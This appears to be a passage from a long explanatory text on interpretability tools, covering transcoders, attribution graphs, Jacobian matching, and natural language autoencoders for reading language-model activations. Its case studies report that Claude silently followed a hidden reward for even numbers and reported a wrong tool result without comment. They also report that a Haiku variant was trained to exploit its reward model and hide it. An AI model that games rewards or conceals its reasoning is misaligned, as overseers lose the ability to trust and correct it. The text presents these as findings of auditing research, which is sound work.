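These are the equations of a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is MLP(x) instead of x. Each latent has an *encoder vector* (a row of W_enc), which determines how active it is, and a *decoder vector* (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. A transcoder is itself an MLP, usually much wider than the original. It is simpler only in that few of its hidden units are active on any one token.

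Replacing an MLP with a simpler part helps when a researcher wants to follow an effect from one layer to the next. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes the activation before the MLP and another describes the activation after it. A latent in the first autoencoder affects a latent in the second through the MLP's neurons. Which neurons are on depends on the input, so the effect can change with the input too. This happens even in the |x| network, where the slope changes sign with x.

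A transcoder moves the on-off switch inside the latent. Between one latent's decoder vector and a later latent's encoder vector, there is only the running sum of the residual stream. At a given token, latent i therefore contributes

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

to a later latent j, where d_i is the decoder vector of i and e_j is the encoder vector of j. The activation z_i depends on the input. The dot product is fixed once training ends.

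For example, let d_i = (2, 1, 0) and e_j = (0.5, −0.2, 0.7). The fixed weight is their dot product, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so latent i contributes 2.4 when its activation is 3. Suppose another early latent has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1.5, and the constant for j is −0.3. Latent j then receives 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.6 and is active. On a second input where z_i is 0.5 and the other latent's activation is unchanged, latent j receives 0.4 − 1.5 − 0.3 = −1.4 and stays at zero. The weights 0.8 and −1.5 are the same for every input, so a researcher needs to compute them only once. If the two latents are at different tokens, an attention head has to carry the information between them. The contribution then also depends on the head's fixed matrices and on its attention weight between the two tokens, which varies with the input.

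Because a transcoder's weights are fixed, researchers can study a latent without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one transcoder latent in GPT-2 Small's first layer by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the latent seems to respond to Polish surnames. This result describes the transcoder, and it holds for GPT-2 only as far as the transcoder matches the MLP.

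Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether people can interpret the latents. They mixed 50 latents from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder and judged each without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's, a difference too small to conclude much from. Replacing one MLP with a transcoder raised the model's loss by about as much as using a sparse autoencoder of similar sparsity, or less.

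### Latents that write to several layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same idea can appear many times. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". Using per-layer transcoders, the study found a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the network may have to keep strengthening a piece of information to stop later additions from outweighing it.

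A *cross-layer transcoder* can represent the whole chain with one latent. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} z_k, summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where z_k holds the latents that read at layer k and D_{k→ℓ} holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. Training minimizes the reconstruction error of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. For a prompt about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

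A shorter path is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the original network takes. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computation to train. For a model with L layers, they need L(L + 1)/2 sets of decoder vectors. That is 153 sets for 17 layers, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for the open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Barez and colleagues found only a few studies that use cross-layer transcoders, and think the difficulty of training them is a likely reason.

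### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which 235 were active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

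The full *replacement model* uses the transcoder's outputs in place of every MLP's. Attention still runs normally, but on a residual stream changed by earlier replacements. Each latent therefore receives inputs unlike those in its training data, and the errors build up. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about 50 per cent of the time.

Small errors in each layer are enough to produce such a result. If each of 17 replaced layers kept the top token in 96 per cent of cases, and the failures were independent, all 17 together would keep it in about 50 per cent of cases (0.96¹⁷).

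Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder than ordinary text in one respect by leaving out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. They also left out tokens that the original got wrong, so the 50 per cent figure does not measure how often the replacement repeats the original's mistakes, which a high-fidelity surrogate should do.

### An exact match on one prompt

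To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They run the original network on the prompt and store its attention patterns, the factors by which it rescales the residual stream before each layer, and the output y of every MLP. They then run the transcoder with the stored attention and rescaling, and add the error y − ŷ to its output ŷ at each layer and position. The sum is y, so every activation and output probability exactly matches the original's.

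This match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality, because any transcoder would achieve it, even an untrained one. For example, if the flat line ŷ = 1/2 replaces the |x| network, its error at 0.7 is 0.2, and adding that error gives the correct output, 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. But if the input changes to 0.8 and the error term stays at 0.2, the replacement still gives 0.7 instead of 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point when they compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it everywhere else.

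The shares of the output that come from the latents and from the added errors can vary. An *attribution graph* shows both contributions. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. The value of an edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times a weight, which sums all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold is applied, like the 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.3 above. *Error nodes* have edges leading out but none leading in, because the transcoder doesn't model where the errors come from.

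The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens without stopping at an error node. To compute it, they ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If the output gets 80 per cent of its input from a latent and 20 per cent from an error node, and that latent gets 75 per cent from the tokens and 25 per cent from an error node, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

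On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. Both had 10 million latents. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average across a larger set of prompts. Even so, 39 per cent of the influence in the cross-layer transcoder's graph started at error nodes.

Much of the gap may come from path length rather than accuracy. A second measure, completeness, gives credit for nodes whose inputs are only partly explained, and it was nearly equal on this prompt, at 0.80 and 0.78. If each step keeps about 80 per cent of the influence, 2.3 steps keep 60 per cent and 3.7 steps keep 44 per cent. The comparison is rough because the path lengths come from the prompt about capitals.

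The graphs are too large to read in full, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87 and one with 55 nodes had 0.70.

The method fails completely on some prompts. In one, a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. Transcoders probably reconstruct such text badly because their training data contained little of it, but a safety team would particularly want to understand these prompts.

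Freezing attention hides another part of the mechanism. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a latent that is active just after "(B)". It does not show how the model selected 1945 as the right answer, because that selection happens in attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Why 98.7 per cent may mean less than 50

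Other published agreement figures are much higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of the small open model Qwen3-0.6B with per-layer transcoders and report 98.7 per cent agreement on the top token. They studied how an AI agent stores facts about its user, decides whether to update them, and uses them to answer questions. They tested 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, at one token per prompt, so 148 of 150 tokens matched. In the second task, the model chooses between only four words, including ADD and DELETE.

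To trace circuits, Mao and colleagues used a local replacement model with frozen attention, frozen rescaling and error terms. They do not say whether any of these corrections were on when they tested its agreement with the original model. The average KL divergence from the original was only 0.0004, which would be remarkably low for 28 layers of uncorrected transcoders. If the corrections were on, they guaranteed a near-perfect match, and rounding could explain the two tokens that differed.

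They found no circuit in this model for extracting facts, and they cite the 98.7 per cent figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That inference is valid only if the transcoders ran without error terms.

| Stand-in | What it takes from the original's run | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Full cross-layer replacement of the 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Nothing | Same top token in about 50 per cent of cases |
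| Local replacement model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Attention, rescaling and all errors | Exact on one prompt, by construction |
| Per-layer replacement of Qwen3-0.6B (Mao and colleagues) | Unclear for this test | Same top token in 98.7 per cent of cases |

A more demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compare how they respond. Ameisen and colleagues did this with attention frozen in both. One layer after the change, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

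Another of their tests was more encouraging. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and measured the effect on later latents in the original network. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence values in the graph.

### From Austin to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied these tools to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

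They grouped the latents in the attribution graph by meaning. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. The word "capital" activated latents that promote naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas latents to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two explanations are not exclusive. At this point, these findings described only the replacement model.

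They then tested the description in Haiku itself. They used the transcoder to compute how the MLP outputs would change if a group of latents had different values, imposed those changes up to a chosen layer, and let Haiku's own MLPs compute the rest. Ameisen and colleagues describe a version of this technique that also freezes attention.

Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents and made Haiku output other state capitals, but hardly changed the latents for naming a capital. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made Haiku output words that were not capitals. Lindsey and colleagues also took the California latents from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents in the original prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento".

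Part of this was guaranteed. In the numerical example above, switching off latent i lowers the input to latent j by 2.4 whatever the original network is like, because both latents belong to the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues point out that some effects on latents are trivial in this way, and they rely mostly on changes in the model's answer.

Haiku's own later layers produced the new answer, Sacramento, so the change shows that the directions labelled Texas and California affect Haiku's output as the graph predicts. If Haiku had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin, we would not expect swapping the state to change the capital.

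It is weaker evidence that Haiku normally reaches the answer through Texas, because an intervention can make a network use a route that it does not use on its own, as the experiments with distributed alignment search showed. The suppression tests are more direct evidence about ordinary use, but Lindsey and colleagues did not just remove the latents. They set them to negative multiples of their original values, which latents never take in an ordinary run. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting latents to zero often changes the output too little, and suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism. In this case, the shortcut could also keep the answer at Austin when the latents are set to zero. The experiments don't show how much each route contributes to the answer.

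Ameisen and colleagues got less consistent results for the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had kept the tens and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Both results fit the separation between the paths, since only the last digit changed, but the exact digit was predictable in only the first test.

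The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist in particular contexts, and do not guarantee that Haiku answers other two-step questions the same way.

### Uses in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. An attribution graph attempts this for one prompt. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes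 of incidents. This change concerns where the team spends its effort and is not evidence for or against the Dallas result.

Outside Anthropic, the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs with error nodes for models that already have transcoders. It also lets users set latents to any value and see how the original model's output changes.

Mao and colleagues went on to use transcoder latents to diagnose why an agent gives a wrong answer. The agent may have failed to store a fact, updated it wrongly or misread it later. Their diagnostic identified the faulty stage correctly 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for a language model that read the agent's records and 67.4 per cent for a trained probe. This accuracy can be checked against known failures even if the circuits behind the diagnostic are partly wrong. Mao and colleagues do not try to correct the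 agent by amplifying the latents, because amplification proved fragile once the whole memory system was running.

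## Can a replacement give the right outputs by different steps?

Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku can support or undermine a circuit found with a transcoder, but nobody can compare that circuit with the true one, which is unknown. Researchers can make the comparison in small networks whose steps they wrote by hand or can read from the weights. In some of these networks, a transcoder gives the right outputs by steps that the network never takes.

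### A latent that memorizes one input

Olah extended the |x| network to compute ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i) for each of many coordinates x_i. In the training inputs, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the right mechanism, with one latent for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side.

Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical, using the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra latent, which adds

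p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. The dot product p·x is the sum of the first three coordinates, which is 3 at p. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the latent has an activation of 1 at p and adds (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is the correct output. On other inputs it is active only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2, which is impossible if any of them is zero or negative. Olah calls this a "datapoint feature". The original network has nothing like it and treats p the same way as any other input.

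The extra latent improves sparsity. The correct mechanism needs three active latents at p, while the memorizing latent can replace them with one, so two fewer latents are active on one input in twenty. This requires the three ordinary latents to be off at p, and Olah found that they had rotated to make this happen. A latent could do this by responding to x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2 instead of x₁. That is 0 at p and still 0.7 at (0.7, 0, 0, …), but it is 0.5 at (0.7, 0.4, 0, …), where it should be 0.7. Memorization therefore causes errors on other inputs, and the gain in sparsity has to outweigh them. In Olah's tests, whether the memorizing latent appeared depended on the product of the repeated point's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

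This complicates work on language models, because their training text repeats some passages many times. A model may well memorize such a passage, in which case a transcoder latent for the passage correctly reflects the model. But the latent would look the same if only the transcoder had memorized it.

### Matching the slopes

Changing the input slightly reveals how the memorizing latent differs from the original network. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). If the memorizing latent is the only one active, p·x falls to 2.9 and the outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). This difference appears in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives. For these three coordinates, the original network's Jacobian at p has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorizing latent's has 1s everywhere.

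Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. Here it is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians would cost too much in a language model. In Gemma 3 4B, where an activation has 2,560 numbers, the Jacobian of one MLP has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor, and is cheap to compute. In the toy network this removed the memorizing latent, although the ordinary latents for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

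Training can satisfy the Jacobian penalty without fixing the mechanism. For example, a latent ReLU(100x − 69.9) with a decoder weight of 0.01 has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 0.7. It adds 0.001 to the output but 1 to the slope, so it can correct the Jacobian while barely increasing the sparsity penalty. Olah reduced this problem with a sparsity penalty that is closer to counting active latents than to summing their activations.

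A perfect match may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large part for the active feature and nine small parts for functions that don't matter on this input. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would copy the nine irrelevant parts too. But this argument depends on superposition, which recent studies of single neurons have called into question.

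Jacobians can also be used to measure faithfulness in real models. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace, in the 18-layer model from Anthropic's circuit-tracing work. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders got larger. One cause is that each active latent responds to a single direction of the input, so a transcoder with 88 active latents ignores small changes in all but 88 directions. The paper proposes replacing latents with a sparse set of linear maps, each of which transforms the whole input when active. For |x|, one map would multiply positive inputs by 1 and another would multiply negative inputs by −1. These maps matched the MLPs' Jacobians substantially better than transcoders did.

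Addition may be a real case of a transcoder using different steps from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues note that transcoders describe addition through latents for individual sums, such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them by simple transformations. If so, the transcoder replaces the model's method with a lookup table that still gives the right digits.

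*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. Any short list of active latents leaves out much of the Jacobian, so a low score does not prove that the mechanism is false. If an MLP responded equally to changes in all 2,560 directions, even the best transcoder with 47 active latents would score only √(47/2560), or about 0.14. Scoring groups of latents separately is more informative. Those that each match a single neuron reach about 0.3 by themselves, and all the others together reach about 0.05. In one type of transcoder, these other latents stayed fairly close to their random starting values, with a median similarity of 0.48, compared with about zero for the neuron-like latents. This helps explain why the other latents vary between training runs.

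### A two-step calculation in one step

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom than Olah's, because a latent that reads an early layer can write to every later MLP. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the effect of this freedom on a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes

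e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e, g and the answer, i, are all 1. If d changes to 1, e is still 1 but g is not, and the answer is 0. Each of these numbers has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one without removing the others.

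Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. It used eight latents, which all read a, b, c and d directly. Four each detected one of the four combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the answer. The other four each detected that one XOR was false and corrected the outputs.

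The transcoder is a lookup table, so a circuit drawn from it would lead straight from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on the intermediate results, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders, trained for comparison, kept the intermediate step. Their second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, even though a, b, c and d were still available in the residual stream.

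The shortcut is attractive because extra decoder vectors add almost no penalty. If the rule limits the number of active latents, a latent that is already active can write to more layers without counting again toward the limit. Other designs penalize the length of a latent's decoder vectors after joining the vectors for all layers into one. Nine decoder vectors of length 1 make a joined vector of length √9 = 3, so the penalty for writing to nine layers is three times the penalty for writing to one. With nine separate latents, it would be nine times as large.

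Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the nine lengths instead, so that each extra layer's vector adds its full length to the penalty. They also suggest letting a latent write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of sets of decoder vectors from 3,240 to about 400, but would still allow shortcuts within the five layers. They had not tested either idea. Another researcher tried adding up the lengths for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

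### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Lange and colleagues next looked for the same tendency in GPT-2 Small, training cross-layer and per-layer transcoders under matched conditions. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output in the cross-layer graphs came from latents in the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

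One would expect this if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if they work as intended. They are meant to merge a chain of latents that repeat the same concept, such as the seven-step path for Copenhagen, into one early latent. The counts show that work has moved to the early layers, but not whether the later layers were computing something new or repeating earlier results. The comparison in Gemma also used transcoders from two developers, so other differences in training may have contributed.

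For example, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, one group of latents promotes forms of the word "sell", another promotes present-tense verbs, and together they produce the answer. The cross-layer graph has no group that promotes present-tense verbs, and it suggests that Gemma simply memorized the passage.

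The present-tense latents seem to be more than part of a memorized licence. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering them in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence that Lange and colleagues had invented. However, they acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma. The model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the middle step exists only in the per-layer transcoder. Steering doesn't rule that out, because it can work even along directions that Gemma doesn't normally use.

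*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But if several layers compute a feature together, as the design assumes, no single neuron should match it closely even if the connections are faithful.

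### Matching the state after every layer

Olah gives a reason to expect that the steps transcoders use can't differ much from the network's. A per-layer transcoder has to predict the network's real state after each layer, and it has only one nonlinear step to do it. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program.

The memorizing latent shows that some divergence is possible even within one step. The XOR network is a bigger problem for the argument, because the cross-layer transcoder also matched the state after each layer, but computed the second state from the inputs when it should have used the first state. A sorting program could likewise have the right list in memory at every step while computing each list from the original rather than from the previous one. The argument is therefore more convincing for per-layer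 transcoders.

### A language model with readable neurons

These toy networks show that a transcoder can fail, but not how closely it usually follows a network trained on text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model in which they could measure this, and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on for any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight vectors that can be read from the weights. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. They scored 87 per cent on an automated interpretability test where guessing gives 50 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

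They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, to reproduce the output of the middle layer's MLP. For each real neuron, they then found the most similar latent. The table gives the average cosine similarities, including those for other sparsity rules.

| Sparsity rule | Autoencoder, output vectors | Transcoder, output vectors | Transcoder, input vectors |
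|---|---|---|---|
| Eight active latents | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Four active latents | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sixteen active latents | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BatchTopK | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.24.

The transcoder's lead is surprising because the autoencoder seems to have the easier job. The autoencoder's input is the same output it has to reconstruct, and the data fit its assumptions exactly, since every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder does better because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour as well as its outputs, which rules out some dictionaries that are merely convenient for reconstruction. The lead persisted under every sparsity rule they tried, so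 it does not depend on the transcoder having exactly the same form as the MLP.

This supports transcoders over sparse autoencoders for finding a layer's mechanism, but the recovery was far from complete. The transcoder's outputs were nearly perfect, with a normalized error of about 0.01. But its input vectors, which determine when a latent is active, had an average similarity of only 0.56 to the real ones. A vector with that similarity has less than a third of its squared length along the true direction. The transcoder also had the same number of units and the same sparsity rule as the layer, so it could have represented the mechanism exactly, an advantage it would not have with a commercial model.

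In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the same MLP with an ordinary one that had 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. Its normalized error was 0.078. Each of its neurons combined the functions of many original neurons, about 150 of which accounted for 80 per cent of the association. One neuron had four unrelated functions, including predicting parts of the body and expressions of time. Anyone who interpreted the small MLP's neurons one by one would wrongly conclude that the original had polysemantic neurons.

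### Does it matter if the outputs are always right?

A commenter on the XOR study asked whether the transcoder would fail on inputs other than 1 and −1, and said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. This is a sensible demand, but new inputs may not expose a shortcut. Consider a one-step formula for the answer of the XOR network:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3).

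Each term corresponds to one of the four true combinations, and none uses e, f, g or h. The formula nevertheless agrees with the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two can disagree outside that range. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0.

A single intervention on an input inside the range also distinguishes the network from the formula. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to zero changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, whereas the formula predicts no change. This is why Šekrst and Geld give some credit to interventions whose results researchers measure in the original model. A substitute that misrepresents the computation will tend to predict effects that do not appear in that model.

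Lange answered the commenter with a case in which even testing unfamiliar inputs doesn't help. Repeated addition and the method taught in school both multiply whole numbers correctly. For 34 × 12, the first adds up thirty-four 12s. The second works out 4 × 12 = 48 and 30 × 12 = 360, and adds them. Both give 408, and they agree on every other pair of whole numbers, so we can't determine which one a machine uses from its outputs alone.

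The difference in steps affects the output when something interferes with the calculation. If a fault skips the last addition, repeated addition gives 396 and the school method gives 48. A monitor that detects the number 360 would work on the machine using the school method, but on the machine using repeated addition, 360 would be only the running total after thirty additions, not a separate product.

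The commenter is right about a person who will only run the intact machine on new numbers, because the wrong account of its procedure would still predict every answer correctly. Researchers usually want to do more with a network. Lange and colleagues want to know whether a model that solves a mathematical problem performs the intermediate calculations. Bushnaq and colleagues want to edit a network's weights and predict the result, which they consider difficult with surrogates whose functions have a different form from the network's. For both purposes, a surrogate that gives the right output on every input must also use the right steps.

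## When a second language model describes activations in words, what has been explained?

A researcher who has trained a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder still has to work out what its latents mean. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead describes an activation directly in English. It resembles a sparse autoencoder with a short text in place of the list of latents. One language model writes the text, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

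### From an activation to a text and back

Both models are adapted copies of the original network. For an activation h at layer ℓ, scaled to length 1, they work as follows:

1. The *verbalizer*, a complete copy, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and h takes the place of that token's embedding.
2. The verbalizer writes a text z, made up of four or five short passages.
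3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that ends at layer ℓ, reads z without access to h. A fitted linear map with a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.

Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because the error can't be differentiated through a choice of words. Reinforcement makes texts with a small reconstruction error more likely and other texts less likely.

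Unadapted copies of the network failed at this. The verbalizer had not been trained on middle-layer activations in place of words, so it produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a *warm start*. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

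The reconstruction error does not depend on whether people can read the text. In some early runs without the warm start, the texts turned into gibberish while the explained variance rose. The main training therefore penalizes the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. This penalty keeps the style of the texts close to fluent English, but it does not check whether they are true.

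### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

One case study uses the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Opus wrote the second line, the NLA's texts already mentioned a rabbit. This suggests that Opus plans its rhyme in advance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the idea by editing a text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the reconstructor on both versions, and took the difference Δ between the two estimates. They then changed the real activation at the line break to

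h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength, and let the original network finish the couplet. With α at 0.5 or more, which means adding a vector at least half as long as the activation itself, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced odd phrases like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

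This procedure only adds a vector to h, so it keeps everything in h that the text did not capture. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the reconstructor's estimate from the edited text, Opus's rhyme did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might simply promote that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's texts and added the resulting vector at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The behaviour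 was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

Other case studies used checks that did not involve the reconstructor. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without comment. The texts suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

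Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the model that scores its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA could identify this as the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its texts may reflect knowledge in its own weights as well as the activation. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can use the texts whichever source they draw on, but they are weaker evidence about what the model was computing at the token the activation came from.

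Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that many specific claims in the texts were false, that the verbalizer might infer things the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words. They advise reading for recurring themes, giving more weight to claims that reappear at several tokens, and confirming findings by other methods. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is worded less carefully. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read such descriptions will treat the texts as testimony.

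### A description that identifies without explaining

Šekrst and Geld's main objection concerns the reconstruction score. They imagine a text stating that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim *identifies* the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it, while the second *characterizes* what the activation does. If the second claim adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it does not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class", lowers the score only to the extent that the new wording makes the reconstruction less accurate.

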